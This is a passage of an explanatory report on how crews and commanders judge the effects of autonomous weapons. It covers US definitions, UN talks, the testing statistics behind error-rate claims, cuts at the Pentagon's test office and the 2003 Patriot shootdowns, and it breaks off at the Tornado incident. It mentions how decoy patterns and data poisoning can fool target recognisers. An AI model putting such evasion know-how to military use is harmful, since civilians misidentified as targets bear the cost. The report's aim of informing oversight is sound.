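# How Operators and Commanders Come to Understand the Effects of Autonomous Weapons: Testing, Training, Doctrine and Modification

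## What does it mean to understand an autonomous weapon's effects?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Ship-mounted guns that fire at incoming missiles have worked this way for decades, as have drones that hunt for enemy radars. Newer designs add image recognition and other forms of artificial intelligence. Because nobody picks the individual target at the moment of attack, the people who use such a weapon have to judge its likely effects beforehand, meaning what it will probably strike, miss and damage in a given place, period and set of conditions. This task falls mostly to the operator, who operates the weapon or the platform that carries it, and the commander, who authorises or directs its use and answers for those who operate it.

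### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Most writers start from the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets United States policy and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. These definitions classify weapons by whether a person or the weapon itself selects the target.

After an autonomous weapon is activated, no person chooses its targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area and dives on enemy radar transmitters when it detects them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. The crew chooses the area, but which radar the drone hits depends on which one is transmitting.

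An operator-supervised autonomous weapon works in the same way, except that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The standard example is a warship's close-in defence gun, which tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself while a crew member watches and can halt it.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. For example, a homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen enemy aircraft is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself the whole way. Software that only recommends targets to a person falls outside all of these categories. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, treat such decision-support systems separately, arguing that criticisms of one kind of military software often don't apply to another.

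The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones under one operator. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each strike. In Just Security's reading, this procedure makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. The phrase "specific target group" is also hard to apply. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for single tanks nearby, the directive does not settle whether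 the operator can still be said to have selected them. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

People also disagree about how much the word "autonomous" should cover. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American definition the "standard view" and note that it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, though the American directive explicitly excludes mines. Britain's 2017 doctrine was much narrower, covering only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so Britain could say that it had no autonomous weapons. It has since softened the wording. Lundgren and Wood also object to definitions that require a weapon to learn while in use. Such a weapon almost certainly could not go through the testing required for fielding, so the definition would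 settle the argument in advance.

Governments have debated the same question in Geneva, where an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons worked on a common text from 2024 to 2026. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, including those whose target parameters an operator set. Delegations disagreed about the word "lethal". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports the objection that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. The 2026 wording still refers to loss of life, which Lundgren and Wood find too broad because debris from an interceptor built only to hit missiles can kill people on the ground. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted the text on the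 understanding that the definition is descriptive and leaves later understandings open. No treaty settles the definition, and the November 2026 conference ended with an agreement to keep talking until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The broad definition of an autonomous weapon is the useful one for judging effects, because they become hard to judge as soon as a sensor reading, rather than a person, determines the target. This is true whether the software is simple or complex.

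### Why a shell is easier to foresee

A gunner aims a shell at a point. The shell may fall short or wide, but misses scatter around that point in a known pattern, and the flight lasts about a minute. Before firing, the gunner, or an observer who can see the ground, can ask who is near the point.

The user of an autonomous weapon sets a description of the target, an area and a period. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, calls the description a "target profile". It might consist of the shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. Once activated, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match the profile, so which vehicle it strikes, when and where depend on what comes past. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that users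 therefore do not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what will trigger a strike or who will be nearby.

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon meant for army troop carriers wrongly matches one civilian lorry in every thousand it observes. On a quiet road where 20 civilian lorries pass during the period, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent. For the same weapon with the same error rate, on a road crowded with 2,000 lorries carrying families away from the fighting, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. These calculations assume that the error rate stays constant and that errors are independent. Those assumptions are generous, because lorries of one make share an outline, and rain, dusk or enemy decoys can shift the rate for all of them together.

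A strike on one of those lorries would be an unintended engagement, which the directive defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The Department of Defense lists many possible causes, including coding errors, human error, jamming and unanticipated situations. Several involve an enemy trying to cause the failure. The ICRC infers that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

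Armed forces have mostly dealt with this question by restricting how they use autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and under the supervision of an operator who can intervene. Many of the weapons are fixed in position. A gun that can fire only at fast objects approaching a ship on the open sea has few possible victims, so its crew can foresee its effects fairly well, but the operator of an autonomous drone over a town could not be as confident.

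### Predicting, understanding and explaining

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes between requiring military AI to do what people expect and requiring that people can understand why it does so. The ICRC also asks that users be able to explain what the weapon did. Prediction here means saying beforehand what the weapon will do in given conditions, and how often it will do something else. Understanding means knowing how its sensors, target profile and software produce a strike. Explanation means showing afterwards why a particular strike happened.

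A person can understand how an autonomous weapon works without being able to predict its effects. Anyone can learn how a landmine's pressure fuse works in a minute, but the soldier who lays the mine cannot say who will step on it, or in which year. AI does add new sources of error, but such a mine contains no computer and is still among the autonomous weapons whose effects are hardest to foresee. This helps put in proportion one of the stronger claims about AI. The ICRC (2026) argues in an advocacy paper that AI, especially the non-deterministic kind, "exponentially increases unpredictability".

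People who use image recognition can often predict how well it will perform without understanding how it works. Suppose a system finds 97% of the tanks in thousands of test images of a desert. A crew can rely on that figure in the same desert even if no engineer knows which features of the images the software responds to. If the crew moves to a snowy forest, the figure is of little help, and they have no other basis for predicting how well the system will find tanks.

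Investigators can explain what a weapon did even if nobody predicted it or fully understood how the weapon works. With a recording of the sensor data, they might establish that a weapon hit a bakery van because the van's hot engine and square outline matched a troop carrier's, although nobody had foreseen this and the designers had not known how heavily the software weighed engine heat. Conversely, a munition may be well understood and have a long record of trials, but if it destroys itself on impact and sends back no data, investigators cannot explain why it hit the wrong target on a particular occasion.

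Understanding how a weapon works is useful mainly because it helps people predict the weapon's effects in conditions where it has not been tested. The ICRC makes a comparison with guided bombs, which are not autonomous weapons. A crew that knows a bomb follows a reflected laser beam can work out that smoke may defeat it, and a crew that knows a bomb relies on GPS will worry about false signals. Both crews can see the danger without a trial in those exact conditions. This kind of reasoning is better for identifying a risk than for quantifying it, and it does not replace testing.

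### What the law of war asks an attacker to foresee

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. The user of an autonomous weapon must therefore foresee that whatever triggers a strike will be a lawful target when the weapon strikes. This is easier with a tank, which is military by nature, than with a bus, which may carry soldiers at one time and civilians at another.

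The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage depend on where and when the weapon strikes, and the user has to estimate them without knowing the place or the time.

The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Unless an operator can intervene after an autonomous weapon is activated, they must do nearly all of this beforehand.

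The ICRC reads these rules strictly. In its view, an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, since no human assessment can come later, and the user must ensure at that point that every possible strike, across the whole area and period, would be lawful. The ICRC considers launching a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain "tantamount to blind firing". It accepts that views differ on when an attack begins. It also limits its standard to reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances; without that limit, the standard would demand a certainty that no weapon offers. The American directive aims to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, and it states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. The directive is a policy on weapon failures, so it does not contradict the ICRC on the law. But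 someone must decide what level is acceptable, and that person needs a figure or at least a reasoned estimate.

Governments have moved some way towards the same idea. The expert group's draft report of July 2026 included a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that passage. States also have a separate duty to review new weapons for legality, but a review looks at a weapon's normal or expected uses and cannot clear each attack in advance.

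### What the operator and the commander each need to know

The Department of Defense requires training and doctrine that give operators and commanders an understanding of a weapon's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The requirement is the same for both groups, although they need different parts of this knowledge for their jobs.

An operator at the console needs to know which mode the weapon is in, which steps it will carry out by itself and which it leaves to the crew. The operator also needs to know what a false track looks like on the screen, how to stop an engagement, and how late it can still be stopped. The directive therefore requires the display to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the weapon's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

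A commander does not need most of that knowledge. The commander has to decide whether to use the weapon in a particular place at a particular time, which depends on facts the operator may never see, such as the route refugees are taking, the position of friendly units and the target's value to the wider operation. The commander also has to know the conditions in which the weapon was tested and how much current conditions differ from them. Wood and colleagues observe that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter far more. The commander sets most of those limits. If the commander misjudges the area, even an expert operator can carry out an unlawful strike. A careful commander still relies on the operator to notice when the information on the screen stops making sense.

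### Doctrine, procedures and rules of engagement

Doctrine is a force's official guidance on how it fights and uses its weapons. Tactics, techniques and procedures apply that guidance at unit level. Tactics are ways of arranging and using forces against an enemy, techniques are ways of doing a particular task, and procedures are standard steps in a set order. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. For a radar-hunting drone, doctrine might reserve the weapon for opening a path through air defences. A tactic might be to send the drones in from two directions, a procedure might require a second person to check the boundary of the search area before launch, and the rules of engagement might forbid launches within ten kilometres of a civilian airport.

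Procedures for using a weapon can shape its effects as much as engineering does. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on. The Department of Defense classes them as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets an operator selected. If a crew ignores those procedures, the seeker is more likely to find other targets.

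Foreseeing those effects thus depends on work by different people. Testers establish how the weapon behaves in particular environments, against particular targets and countermeasures, with one version of the software. Training passes this knowledge to crews and commanders who were not at the tests. Doctrine, procedures and rules of engagement then limit use to the conditions that the tests covered. The directive requires the senior officers who run American operations to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, operator training and doctrine. A modification can make the test results out of date without any visible change to the training or the rules. If a technician loosens the matching threshold in the field so that the weapon finds more targets, the test report, the crew's certificates and the boundary on the map all stay the same, even though they apply to the weapon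 as it was before the change.

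## What must testing show before a commander can foresee the effects?

Before sending an autonomous drone over a road, a commander needs to know, at least roughly, how often it will mistake a civilian lorry for a troop carrier. Testers have to measure that rate in trials because they can't work it out from the design. The rate means little unless the commander also knows how many trials were run and under what conditions. Armed forces gather this evidence in stages, starting with software checks and continuing after units receive the weapon.

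### The stages of testing

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the intended use. Suppose a drone's specification requires it to recognise a troop carrier from one kilometre away in daylight. Engineers verify this by measuring recognition at that distance. Validation might then reveal that crews will mostly fly at dusk, so the drone would be unsuitable even if it met the specification. Verification also shows users whether the basic safeguards work, such as the abort command, the timer that ends the search and the boundary the drone must not cross. Programmers wrote the rules for these functions, so engineers can inspect the code as well as watch the behaviour.

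Image recognition is harder to verify. According to the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, such software derives its logic from patterns in training data, so testers have no hand-written rule for "troop carrier" to inspect. Training twice on the same data can produce two different models. A test result for one trained model therefore does not automatically apply to the next one from the same manufacturer.

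In developmental testing, engineers try the weapon under controlled conditions while they can still change the design. They might vary the distance, then the light, then the angle of view, to find where recognition starts to fail. Users learn the weapon's limits and typical mistakes from these tests. The manual separates the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, because a model could otherwise score well only because its developers had, knowingly or not, fitted it to the test data. The fourth set must include examples unlike the training data, and it may contain synthetic images as well as real ones. Testers must also consider that a model compressed to fit the weapon's small onboard computer may perform differently from the version that did well in the laboratory.

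Problems cost less to fix at this stage, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

In operational testing, typical users operate the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. This comes closest to what a commander wants to know, because it measures the crew and the weapon together. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for. They must also evaluate whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, and whether the written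 instructions are adequate. A recogniser with excellent scores could still fail an operational test if soldiers cannot tell from the screen that it has stopped recognising anything. But a test with real crews, real vehicles and a team playing the enemy takes weeks to arrange and may yield only a few dozen engagements.

After a weapon is fielded, units meet vehicles, weather and tactics that the tests did not include. The manual calls for timely detection of "data drift", a change in what the sensors see compared with the data used in development. It also calls for ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem, and for criteria, set in advance, that trigger new tests. Monitoring works better for a ship's gun, which logs every track it followed, than for a drone that destroys itself on impact. If jamming cut the drone's link, investigators learn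 mainly from the strikes that people on the ground report.

### The testing clauses of the American directive

The testing section of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems applies however the department buys the weapon, and whether or not the central test office oversees the programme. The department requires evidence that weapons work as anticipated in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries". The word "adaptive" makes this a demanding standard, because a test against a fixed set of decoys shows only how the weapon copes with those decoys. A test is much closer to war when an opposing team can watch the first day's flights and return with better countermeasures on the second.

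Testing must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed but that arises when components interact. For example, two drones might each follow a sensible rule to avoid duplicating the other's search, yet both circle a village and leave a stretch of road unwatched. Testers cannot write a checklist for behaviour that nobody expects, so they have to run the whole system for long periods and study anything unusual.

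The directive also covers operating states, which describe the weapon's status at a given moment, such as searching with a working radio link or tracking without one. A "state transition matrix" describes how the weapon can move from one state to another. Suppose an update lets a drone keep searching after it loses its link. That is a new operating state, and testers must characterise how the drone behaves in it, as the head of operational testing directs. If the update also lets the drone go straight from losing its link to attacking, the matrix has changed, and the whole system may need another operational test, because trials can test two states well without covering a strike that results from moving between them.

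After initial operational testing, any further change must undergo appropriate verification, validation and testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The directive favours automated tools for this, including simulation, whenever feasible. Some changes also require new approval from senior officials, which is separate from retesting.

One clause requires tests of weapons with AI to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. If a new decoy is fooling an army's drones, the army wants a fix within days. But each quick fix produces a version with less evidence behind it than the one it replaces, and a unit could go into combat with software that has had only a week of testing, most of it automated.

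The directive sets no numerical pass mark. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that the testing was consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon for use over a town needs stronger evidence than one for the open sea. The officials decide how much stronger. A Senate committee voted in June 2026 to put testing criteria into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

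### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose a drone encounters civilian vehicles in 300 independent trials and never attacks one. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of getting through all 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.0099. The trials therefore give good grounds for believing that the rate is below about 1 per cent, but not for a much stronger claim.

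After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 such trials, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. These are large numbers of trials for a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, but testers can fly many of them with the warhead removed and record what the drone would have attacked.

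The bound matters because a weapon may encounter many more civilian vehicles in use than in testing. On a road with 2,000 civilian lorries, a failure rate of 1 per cent would produce about 20 wrong matches. The true rate could be far lower, because the bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test results, not a best estimate. Engineers may also have reasons for confidence besides the number of trials. If a gun physically cannot fire at anything slower than a missile, they don't need to test it on 30,000 fishing boats to show that it won't fire at them. Such reasons are much harder to find for a recogniser that learned from images, so confidence in it depends more on the number of trials.

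The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred passes over the same six lorries on one sunny morning may provide little more evidence than six trials, because software that identifies a lorry correctly at nine o'clock will probably identify it correctly at ten. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the intended use. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over six settings, each setting has only 50, and the upper bound for each is nearly 6 per cent. A commander who will fly in only one of those settings should use the figure for that setting.

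### One recogniser on two roads

Even with a well-measured error rate, a commander cannot predict what share of the weapon's targets will be military, because that also depends on the mix of military and civilian vehicles on the road. For example, a recogniser might flag 95 per cent of military vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones on both of the roads below, one carrying mostly civilian traffic and the other mostly an armoured column.

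| | Civilian road | Military road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 10 | 40 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 490 | 10 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 9.5 | 38 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Military share of flagged vehicles | 49% | 99.5% |
| Vehicles classified correctly | 97.9% | 95.6% |

These are averages over many such roads, which is why they include fractions of a vehicle. On the civilian road, about half of the vehicles that the recogniser flags are civilian, so a drone with one warhead that attacks a flagged vehicle at random would hit a civilian vehicle about once in two attacks. On the military road, the same drone with the same software would hit a civilian vehicle about once in 190 attacks.

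The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to include accuracy, precision and recall, and the example shows why a user needs more than one of them. Recall is the share of military vehicles that the recogniser finds, and it is 95 per cent on both roads. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are military, and it falls from 99.5 per cent to 49 per cent on the civilian road. Accuracy is the share of all vehicles classified correctly, and it is higher on the civilian road because it includes the 480 civilian vehicles that the recogniser correctly leaves unflagged. A commander who saw only the accuracy figures would prefer to use the weapon on the civilian road, where about half the flagged vehicles are civilian.

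Testers can measure the 95 and 2 per cent rates, but they cannot know which vehicles will be on the road when the drone is used. The commander has to estimate that from reconnaissance and intelligence, which may be wrong or out of date by the time the drone arrives. A precision figure from a trial with equal numbers of tanks and lorries therefore does not predict precision on a road with a different mix. It is more useful for testers to report the error rates for each kind of vehicle, which the commander's staff can combine with their own estimate of the traffic.

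By the same arithmetic, a recogniser used on the civilian road could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 5,000 if civilian vehicles are to make up no more than one in every hundred it flags. By the rule of three, testers would have to run it on around 15,000 independent civilian vehicles without a single mistake to demonstrate that rate, so it is easier to keep the weapon away from the civilian road.

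### Why results may not carry over to the battlefield

Testers can sample only a few of the situations that a weapon might meet. Ten conditions, such as light, rain, speed and type of load, with four values each, give just over a million combinations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes comprehensive testing as having become challenging for many AI components. Combinatorial testing, which the manual encourages, can cover every pair of values in a few dozen runs. It relies on the assumption that most faults need only one or two conditions to appear. Fuzz testing feeds the software random and unexpected inputs to expose failures. Neither method will reliably find a fault that appears only when several conditions coincide, such as at dusk on a wet road behind one type of trailer.

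Conditions also change after the test. An army repaints its vehicles, civilians start driving surplus military lorries, or trees lose the leaves that hid what was beneath them. Such changes make the test evidence less relevant, even though the weapon is the same. The Department of Defense manual suggests measuring how closely the test data resemble the operational environment, which at least lets planners see the problem. But this requires data from the new environment, and there may be very little before a war begins.

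Deception undermines the statistics more thoroughly, because random trials produce the error rate but an enemy chooses the cases in war. If soldiers discover that a tarpaulin with a certain pattern makes their vehicles look like buses, or makes buses look like their vehicles, they will use it everywhere. An error rate that was 1 per cent in the trials can then rise towards 100 per cent for the disguised vehicles. The manual requires tests of such evasion and of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data that developers use for training or testing. A red team can find many tricks in a month, but the enemy can keep looking for the whole war, probably with captured examples of the weapon.

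Weapons that passed their tests separately may also behave differently together. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that testers can understand a whole system by testing its parts. It covers AI agents, a newer class of software that helps headquarters gather information and plan operations. These agents choose their own sources, use other programs and keep memories from one session to the next, so an agent may change after testing even if nobody updates it. The review leaves out conventional machine learning, and most of its findings do not transfer directly to a drone that recognises tanks. But the concern about combinations does seem to apply, at least when such a drone takes its search area from planning software or shares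 targets with other drones. A correct report from one component can still lead to a wrong strike if the next component treats a ten-minute-old position as current.

Testers usually make up for the shortage of live trials with simulation, which can generate thousands of rare and dangerous situations. The manual relies on it for these cases. But a simulation contains only what its makers put in. If they left out the way dust sticks to a lens, a million simulated flights would give a precise but wrong estimate of the failure rate. The manual therefore requires testers to check how faithfully the simulation represents both the weapon and the environment. In practice this means comparing it with live trials, which are already in short supply. Simulation helps most in extending a good set of live results to nearby conditions, and least with situations its makers didn't anticipate.

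Richard and colleagues frame the general problem as one of building an assurance case, a structured justification with three parts: a claim about the fielded system, evidence from tests, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. In their view, the argument is the weak part, because a programme can complete every planned test and still have no good reason to think that the results describe the system in the field. This problem applies to almost any weapon, including a simple one.

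### Narrower use, staged fielding and limits at run time

Testing is still useful, because armed forces can narrow the claims they ask it to support. Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims about their systems lack support but that narrower ones are recoverable if methods mature. For a weapon, "safe over land" might become "safe against moving armoured vehicles, in daylight, in this desert, with civilians cleared from the area, for 20 minutes". Testers can sample those conditions much more thoroughly than "land". But the narrower the conditions, the less often the weapon can be used, and commanders under pressure will want to stretch them. A narrow claim also protects people only if the crew can tell when its conditions no longer hold. They can easily tell whether it is daylight, but it is much harder to tell whether the area is still clear of civilians.

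Staged fielding means starting with a few units in easy conditions and extending use as evidence accumulates. A navy might first run a new gun in a mode where it tracks and recommends but does not fire, then let it fire under supervision far from shipping lanes. This gives testers data from crews in the field, which no range provides. But by the rule of three, 100 uses without a failure in the first stage only put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 per cent, so rare failures will mostly appear later, when many units have the weapon. People near the first deployments also bear a risk that nobody has fully measured, so it makes sense to start where there are no civilians and leave the places that would yield the most interesting data until later.

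Run-time limits are restrictions that the weapon enforces during use. The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intended, and otherwise to break off or obtain more input from the operator. Such a boundary limits the damage even if the recogniser is wrong about everything inside it, and engineers can verify a boundary much more easily than a recogniser. The boundary still depends on accurate positioning, and false satellite signals could shift the whole area across a river.

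Other software can detect inputs unlike the training data and stop the attack when they appear. Such monitors help when the surroundings are plainly different from the training data, such as a snowy forest when the recogniser was trained in the desert. They are less reliable when a scene looks ordinary but the recogniser misidentifies it with high confidence. Testers also have to measure each monitor's own rates of misses and false alarms. If a monitor stops too many attacks that should have gone ahead, a crew will want to switch it off.

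Where testers cannot produce the evidence, Richard and colleagues suggest a step that takes little effort. Officials could give the existing evidence an expiry condition and name a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For a recogniser, the condition might be a new season, a new software version or the first sighting of a new decoy. Approval would then lapse unless somebody renewed it, rather than continuing until somebody objected.

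### What should reach the crew and the commander

Test reports run to hundreds of pages, and much of their content is of no use at a launch site. The Department of Defense manual requires the test strategy to include model cards, short documents that state a model's purpose, how testers evaluated it and how it performed in various conditions. Their readers are mostly officials and engineers, so a crew needs a similar document written in terms it uses.

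A commander most needs three kinds of information from testing. The first is the conditions tested, including the environments, targets, countermeasures and software version. The second is a list of known failure modes, written so that an operator can recognise them, such as "confuses flatbed lorries carrying pipes with rocket launchers when viewed from behind". The third is the error rate in each setting, with the number of trials, because a single average over desert, town and forest would hide the setting in which the weapon does badly. An entry might read "Desert, daylight, no decoys, version 4.2: flagged 3 of 600 civilian vehicles." A staff officer can work out from this a rate of 0.5 per cent and, with a standard table, an upper bound of about 1.3 per cent.

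The document should name the important conditions that nobody tested. A summary that lists only failures can make an untested condition look as safe as one with no failures in 20 trials. Twenty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, but an untested condition could have any failure rate. Manufacturers and programme offices have little reason to volunteer a list of untested conditions, and an independent tester is better placed to insist on one.

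Armed forces classify known failure modes because an enemy could exploit them. A sergeant without the right clearance may then operate a weapon whose worst failures are described only in a document the sergeant cannot read. Armed forces can address this by turning the finding into an instruction, such as a minimum distance from main roads, without giving the reason. Crews can follow such a rule, but they will find it hard to judge when a new situation calls for the same caution.

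### Cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office

The US military services run most operational tests of their own weapons. In the 1980s Congress created a separate office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, after scandals over weapons that had failed or had been poorly tested, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office approves test plans for major programmes, judges the results and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. For autonomous weapons, the directive also requires it to oversee standards for realistic operational tests, evaluate whether weapons under its oversight have met them, and set standards for collecting data after fielding.

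In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days. The memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and projects that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

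Counts of the earlier staff differ. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, 82 of them civilians. According to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), which cites GAO, authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The office has regained some posts, but unevenly. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to four and then five, while the cyber team is almost back to its old size.

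Funding has fallen more slowly. The letter describes a budget reduction of almost 80 per cent. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document that uses the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, lists $348.7 million for operational testing in 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026. The request for 2027 is $112.4 million, two-thirds less than the year before, and the document gives no reason for the cut.

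GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff who assess individual programmes told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes this to several factors. The staff think weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. This is testimony from people whose office had just lost most of its posts, and GAO gives no count of such weapons. But their concern is plausible, and undocumented shortcomings would be hard to count. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to ensure adequate testing.

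Autonomous weapons must undergo the tests the directive requires, whether or not a programme is on the oversight list. For programmes off the list, the service that wants the weapon also judges whether the tests were good enough. As of February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, and staff told GAO they feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid some testing. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, doubted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the Air Force's own test centre would have the clout to get problems fixed.

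LaPlante also argued that the office's annual report drew the attention of the press and Congress, which made everyone more accountable. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the unclassified annual reports from the office's website. It called the removal a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Crews and commanders can still receive test results through official channels, so the removal mainly affects outsiders who want to check whether a weapon's limits are known and whether anyone has fixed them. On 17 August the files were still on the department's site and only the links to them were gone, and POGO posted links to its own copies.

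## Why have trained crews misread automated weapons?

During the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air defence system shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software could misclassify what its radar tracked. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crews' training and procedures were never changed to reflect those findings. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre. His team read documents from the official inquiries, whose full reports are classified.

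### What a Patriot crew sees

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van, where two soldiers conducted the engagement in 2003. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. The computer classifies each object by comparing its flight path with stored criteria and, as MIT Technology Review described, shows the result as an icon. The crew therefore first sees a symbol that already means "missile" and has to query the system to find out how good the evidence is.

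Patriot also sends a coded radio challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft's transponder should answer it automatically. If the transponder is broken, the crew gets no answer, just as it would from an enemy missile.

Patriot's operators must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because there was too little time for people to manage each step. Hawley thinks the Army came out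 of the war with far too much confidence in it.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, describes how a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The object met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement let them fire at one in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

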